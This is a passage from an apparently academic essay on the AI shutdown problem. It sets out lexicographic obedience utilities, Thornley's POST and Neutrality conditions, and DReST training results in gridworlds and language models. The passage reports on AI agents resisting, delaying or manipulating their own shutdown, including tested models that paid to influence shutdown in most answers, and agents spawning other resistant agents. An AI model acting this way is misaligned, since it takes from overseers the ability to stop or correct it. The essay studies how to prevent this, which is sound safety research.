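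They then consider a robot that wants to do what is best for a person and can act at once, do nothing, or let the person decide. If the robot is certain of its estimate of the person's utilities and thinks the person makes mistakes, deferring is never its best choice, because the person might reject the better option. In 1,000 simulated games, a robot of this kind never deferred. If the person may say that two options are incomparable, a rational person no longer looks error-prone to the robot, and no other action is better than deferring.

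They go too far in concluding that current alignment methods are flawed from the start because these methods force annotators to choose. By their own results, a robot uncertain about the person's utilities may still defer to someone who seems to make mistakes. Forcing choices creates a risk, but its severity depends on whether the system tracks its uncertainty.

They use a different idea for shutdown. Suppose a robot gets a bonus of 15 units for obeying the instruction to shut down or stay on, and can gain at most 10 units from each task by disobeying. It obeys when it has one task, but with two, disobeying could gain it 20 units, so it may resist. A finite bonus would have to grow with the number of tasks. An infinite bonus would make it impossible to compare tasks, since adding 5 or 10 to infinity makes no difference.

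Their solution is a lexicographic utility, which works like alphabetical order. The robot first compares options by whether they obey the instruction, and considers the task only to break ties. Such preferences are non-Archimedean, meaning that no amount of one good can make up for the loss of another. They can be complete, but the robot's ranking of tasks can also have gaps if it learned the ranking from people.

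Strict priority is a problem when outcomes are uncertain. Benavoli and colleagues note that a robot with an absolute rule against killing might refuse to drive, since driving always carries some risk of killing someone. They think an instruction to shut down is clear enough to avoid most of this difficulty. But if the robot gives strict priority to raising the probability that it obeys, it would put even a one-in-a-billion improvement ahead of every task, and it might spend all its time checking its off switch.

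Their model also takes the person's instruction as given. A robot that always obeys may still prefer to be told to stay on, because staying on lets it do more of its tasks, so it may try to influence the instruction. Giving priority to obedience doesn't remove this preference, but a preferential gap between being shut down and staying on might, if training can produce one.

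## Training agents to lack a preference

An agent that prefers to keep running has a reason to interfere with its off switch. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, describes two theorems showing that this problem is hard to avoid if the agent's preferences are complete. Suppose such an agent is indifferent between a shorter run and a longer one. Any improvement to the longer run makes the agent prefer it, so the agent might resist shutdown. If the shorter run improves instead, the agent might seek shutdown, which would probably make it less useful. The agent stays indifferent only if the two runs are exactly equal in value, which will rarely happen.

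An agent with a preferential gap between two options can still lack a preference after one of them is improved, so Thornley proposes training agents to have such gaps between runs of different lengths. The gaps are meant as a backup in case developers fail to train an agent to do what people want, or to be reliably averse to resisting shutdown. Both aims depend on complicated human preferences. For example, avoiding shutdown by manipulating the user counts as resistance, but avoiding it by satisfying the user doesn't. Developers can much more easily observe the length of a run and reward the agent correctly based on it.

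### Preferences only between runs of the same length

A trajectory is a possible life of the agent, the sequence of states and actions up to shutdown. Thornley's condition is:

*Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST): the agent has preferences between many pairs of trajectories of the same length, and no preference between any two trajectories of different lengths.*

Suppose an agent that cares only about paperclips satisfies POST. It prefers making five paperclips to making four if shutdown comes at the same time in both cases. But it has no preference between making five before an early shutdown and making any number before a later one.

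The gap in the running example closes when the bonus exceeds 5 units, but no bonus closes the gap between trajectories of different lengths, so k would have to range over all numbers. Almost any action could slightly affect when the agent is shut down, so its preferences would then determine very few of its choices. POST therefore needs a further rule for uncertain outcomes.

Thornley defines preferences by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X from the pair, and lacks a preference if it would choose randomly between them. This definition excludes agents that respond to having no preference between two options by always keeping the one they have.

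### From POST to Neutrality+

Thornley argues that capable agents in the real world never choose between options that each guarantee a particular length, because every action leaves some chance of each length. An agent that gave a length zero probability could never come to expect it by ordinary updating, whatever evidence it saw, and might accept any bet against it. Thornley makes this argument in reply to the worry that an agent that chooses randomly between lengths would resist shutdown half the time.

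In Thornley's example, the paperclip agent can allow shutdown or spend a paperclip on making early shutdown less likely:

| Option | Chance of early shutdown | Paperclips if early | Paperclips if late | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 90% | 1 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Resist | 10% | 0 | 2 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximizes expected paperclips resists. POST alone doesn't determine what an agent should do. Suppose the agent has a utility function for every number c, and each function adds its c to the value of every longer run. Resisting then has the higher expected utility whenever c is above −0.75, so prospectism and maximality permit either option.

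Thornley therefore adds a principle that an agent with no preference between several lotteries prefers not to pay to shift probability between them. If a wheel decides which free ice cream you get, and you have no preference between the flavours, you won't bribe the server to bias the wheel. Together with an extension of POST to lotteries, this implies:

*Neutrality: if X and Y give some probability to all the same lengths, and X is at least as good as Y given each length and better given at least one, the agent always chooses X.*

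A neutral agent allows shutdown because doing so yields one more paperclip than resisting it, whether shutdown comes early or late. Neutrality supplies a rule that Petersen's DSM lacked, one that stops an agent from spending resources to move between options when it prefers neither.

The added principle is a substantial assumption. Thornley expects ordinary training to instil it, since nobody wants a coffee-fetching robot to bribe the barista for one of two identical cups. But that bribe is a waste because the robot's user is indifferent between the cups, whereas paying can make sense when there is a gap between the options. In the running example, raising the chance of B over A by 50 percentage points is worth 2.5 units when k is 15, so prospectism permits an agent to pay 1 unit for it. An agent could therefore be competent, satisfy POST and still pay to delay shutdown.

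Neutrality also says nothing about options that are better at one length and worse at another. With further conditions, Thornley derives a stronger rule, which Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, state for options that give some probability to the same finite set of lengths:

*Neutrality+: the agent chooses X over Y if Σ u(X | l) > Σ u(Y | l), where the sums run over those lengths.*

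Here u(X | l) is the expected utility of X given that the run has length l. The formula leaves out the probability of each length, so the agent roughly maximizes expected utility as if it couldn't affect when shutdown comes. Allowing shutdown scores 1 + 3 = 4 and resisting scores 0 + 2 = 2. The agent can still invest in the future. Building a machine that would yield no paperclips by an early shutdown but six by a late one scores 0 + 6 = 6, so the agent prefers it to allowing shutdown and making paperclips by hand.

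Even an agent that follows these rules perfectly may resist shutdown, because neutrality allows resistance that requires no sacrifice at any length. It also allows the agent to create other agents that resist shutdown, if doing so looks good enough at every length.

### A reward for varying the length

Scores learned from comparisons would remove the lack of preference, so training has to create it another way. Ordinary reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards, doesn't create it either. If the agent can always tell what situation it is in, some policy without randomness is optimal.

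Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, introduced a reward called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories, or DReST. The agent goes through the same environment many times, and earns less for choosing a length it has already chosen often. It can't see or remember its earlier choices of length, so it can't simply alternate. On the i-th run, its reward for collecting a coin of value c is

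λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m,

where λ is a number between 0 and 1, a is how many times the agent has already chosen this length, and k is now the number of available lengths. The most the agent could collect in a run of that length is m, so dividing by m means that longer runs earn no more just because they offer more coins.

Suppose a run can be short or long, λ is 0.9, and the agent always collects everything it can. Its first run earns 1. Its second earns about 0.95 if it repeats the length and 1.05 if it switches. An agent that always chooses the same length gets about 1.95 over the two runs, while one that tosses a fair coin each time gets slightly more than 2 on average. The penalty grows with repetition, so after ten short runs, another short one earns 0.59 and a long one earns 1.69.

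Two scores measure the result. For a policy π, C is the value of the coins collected and L is the length of the run:

Neutrality(π) = −Σ P(L = l) log₂ P(L = l)

Usefulness(π) = Σ P(L = l) × E(C | L = l) / max E(C | L = l)

The Neutrality score measures how random the agent's choice of length is, using entropy. It differs from the condition called Neutrality, which concerns paying to shift probabilities. With two lengths, the score is 1 if the agent chooses each half the time, about 0.74 if it chooses one 79% of the time, and 0 if it always chooses the same one. Usefulness is the number of coins the agent collects as a share of the most it could collect in a run of the length it chose. Thornley and colleagues prove that any policy that maximizes the expected DReST reward over more than one run gets the highest possible score on both.

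### Agents in gridworlds

The experiments used simple agents in a gridworld, a small board on which an agent moves one square at a time. The agent collects coins until shutdown, which it can delay by stepping on a button. With the DReST reward, the agents learned to collect coins effectively and to choose randomly between earlier and later shutdown. But they learned in a single gridworld and stored their policies in a table, so the experiments couldn't show whether the behaviour would carry over to new environments.

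Cullen and colleagues tested this with neural networks. They trained agents on 976 gridworlds of up to 5×5 squares and tested them on 200 new ones, none of which was a rotation or reflection of a training gridworld. They used two standard training algorithms, PPO and A2C, and repeated each training run with five random seeds. The table gives the average scores on the test gridworlds.

| Algorithm | Reward | Neutrality | Usefulness |
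|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Ordinary | 0.000 | 0.667 |
| PPO | DReST | 0.747 | 0.742 |
| A2C | Ordinary | 0.000 | 0.635 |
| A2C | DReST | 0.769 | 0.742 |

The ordinary reward is the value of each coin collected, and agents trained on it always chose the same length in a given gridworld. Agents trained with DReST varied the length. They were also more useful in gridworlds outside the training set, which surprised the researchers, though the ordinary agents were more useful in the training gridworlds. Cullen and colleagues suggest that choosing randomly keeps an agent from fitting its training environments too closely. The DReST agents still missed about a quarter of the coins they could have collected in the time they had.

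### Language models

The April 2026 version of the paper also reported results for a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B. The researchers later found that the order of the options had partly caused some of their language-model results. A revision dated 7 October 2026 gives new results for four larger models, with the options in random order and some reasoning before each answer.

Each of the 2,048 training prompts describes a task and lets the model choose when it will be shut down and how good its work will be. In one prompt, an analysis can score 5 or 3 if shutdown comes after 50,000 timesteps, and 9 or 7 if it comes after 100,000. A model that satisfies POST should choose randomly between the 5 and the 9, and never choose the 3 or the 7.

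On 500 prompts about new kinds of task, the models trained with DReST had average Neutrality scores from 0.65 to 0.88, compared with at most 0.06 for models trained with an ordinary reward. These scores are estimates from eight answers per prompt, a method that would give a perfectly random model only about 0.90. Every DReST model scored at least 0.99 on Usefulness. Most of the randomness remained when the options stayed in the same order.

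A harder test measured whether the models also satisfied Neutrality, a condition they hadn't been trained on. In one prompt, a legal brief scores 3 if shutdown comes early, which has a 65% chance, and 9 if it comes late. The model can spend time on a script that lowers the chance of early shutdown to 25%, but the brief then scores 1 or 7 instead. Using the script raises the expected score from 5.1 to 5.5 but lowers the actual score by two points whether shutdown comes early or late, so a neutral model shouldn't use it. A follow-up test used cases where such an action would raise the expected score by at most 0.6 points. The table gives the percentage of answers that gave up points to influence shutdown.

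| Model | Main test, ordinary reward | Main test, DReST | Small gains, ordinary reward | Small gains, DReST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87.0 | 67.7 | 70.9 | 44.6 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98.4 | 93.4 | 90.7 | 73.4 |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86.1 | 66.2 | 75.7 | 48.3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94.4 | 75.4 | 92.9 | 71.2 |

DReST lowered the rate at which every model paid to change lengths, but a neutral model would score 0% in every column. In the main test, all four models still paid in about two thirds of their answers or more. They had largely learned to choose randomly between lengths, but had not learned to avoid paying to change them. We would expect this if Neutrality needs more than POST, and it suggests that developers should train for Neutrality directly.

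DReST seems to have lowered the rates by changing how the models treat length in particular, rather than by making every answer more random. Randomness alone would push the rates towards 50%, but two models fell below that in the test with small gains. The DReST models also still influenced shutdown in at least 95% of answers when this improved the work at one length and didn't harm it at the other, but in at most 8% when it would lower the score at both lengths and the expected score too. However, the researchers designed the test with small gains after noticing that the effect was largest in such cases.

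### Gaps, indifference and money pumps

An agent that chooses randomly between a short run and a long one lacks a preference between them on Thornley's definition, but it could be indifferent rather than have a preferential gap. A sweetening test would distinguish the two.

The DReST experiments partly test whether the models lack a preference between lengths or are indifferent. The models almost always chose the better work at a given length, and their choice of length stayed fairly random across prompts with different scores. Indifference would rarely produce this pattern, because the two best options would have to be equally good in most prompts. However, the published averages don't show how the randomness changes as the difference in scores grows.

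None of the experiments included a money pump, since each prompt offered a single choice. The closest test was a control in which the models could pay to make early shutdown more likely. The DReST models did so in at most 2.4% of answers, so a trader would struggle to get them to pay to delay shutdown and then pay again to bring it forward.

Thornley expects agents to avoid money pumps by resolute choice, but nobody has tested whether DReST agents choose this way. The usual money pumps against agents with preferential gaps may not matter much in deployment. If every option leaves some chance of every trajectory length, Neutrality+ ranks all the options, so the agent's preferences are complete and trammelling has no gaps to fill.

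Neutrality+ does allow a different pump, because it violates Independence, the principle about mixtures of gambles that Lederman's argument used. Suppose a coin toss will affect how many paperclips the agent makes:

| Coin | Chance of late shutdown | Paperclips if early | Paperclips if late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 10%, or 90% if the agent pays | 10 | 10 |
| Tails | 50% | 10 | 0 |

Giving up one paperclip before the toss to delay shutdown can't get the agent any more paperclips, but it makes late shutdown a sign that the coin landed heads. This raises the expected number given late shutdown from 1.7 to 6.4, so under Neutrality+ the agent would make the trade. If the coin then lands heads, the agent gets 10 paperclips whether shutdown is early or late, less the one it gave up. It will therefore give up another tenth of a paperclip to restore the original chances, which leaves it with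 less than if it had done nothing.

An agent can foresee the second trade and refuse the first, or resolutely keep to its plan and refuse the second. The more serious problem is that the agent paid to delay shutdown at all. Neutrality+ prevents this when resisting shutdown makes things worse at every trajectory length, but not always when trajectory length is evidence of how well things are going.

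### The cost of neutrality

Thorstad (2026) objects in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that neutral agents give up too much. In his example, a run in a gridworld lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses a button. An ordinary agent presses it and collects both coins on the board, while a neutral agent presses it only half the time. Both get a perfect Usefulness score, because the score compares each run only with other runs of the same length.

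If the agent can collect either one coin in two steps or n coins in five, the neutral agent collects (n + 1)/2 on average. That is half a coin less than the ordinary agent collects when n is 2, and 50 coins less when n is 101. The loss grows without limit as n increases, because the neutral agent still chooses between the two lengths at random.

Thorstad compares such an agent to someone who reasons that they should never pay tax, because they would rather keep the money whether or not they go to jail. This reasoning ignores that paying makes jail less likely. Thornley answers a similar comparison by pointing out that the reasoning fails only for someone who prefers paying and staying free to not paying and going to jail. An agent that satisfies POST has no such preference between trajectories of different lengths, so it isn't making a mistake by its own standards.

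That defends the agent's rationality, but the person who wanted the coins still loses them. Cullen and colleagues accept this loss deliberately. They agree that expected coins would be closer to the ordinary meaning of usefulness. But an agent that maximized expected coins would choose the longer run every time, which would be the preference for staying on that they are trying to prevent. Thorstad recognizes that they know about this trade-off and calls the lost performance a "safety tax". Whether it is worth accepting depends on how likely agents are to resist shutdown when it matters, and he thinks the existing arguments that they would do so in a catastrophe need much more support.

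The tax is probably smaller in practice than in his gridworld, where the agent decides how long it runs. If people decide this instead, they can leave a useful agent on, and it will do as much as it can in the time it has. The tax still applies when an agent has to look after itself. If running out of power counts as shutdown, a neutral robot won't spend time recharging just to last longer. Neutrality+ also makes an agent plan badly when it has good information about its remaining time. In the earlier example, the agent would build the machine even if it were 99% sure of being shut down before the machine made anything. The size of the tax in realistic tasks is still unknown, but Cullen and colleagues plan to measure how useful neutral agents are when longer runs count for more.

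A neutral agent isn't paralyzed in either of the senses used so far, because it always has a permitted option and doesn't stay where it is when it could reach something it prefers. When it takes one coin in a short run over a hundred in a longer one, it gives up nothing that it preferred. The committee with vetoes, by contrast, kept A when every member preferred A+. The neutral agent's choice is a loss for its user, who prefers the hundred coins but accepts the risk of losing them in order to have an agent that is less likely to resist shutdown.
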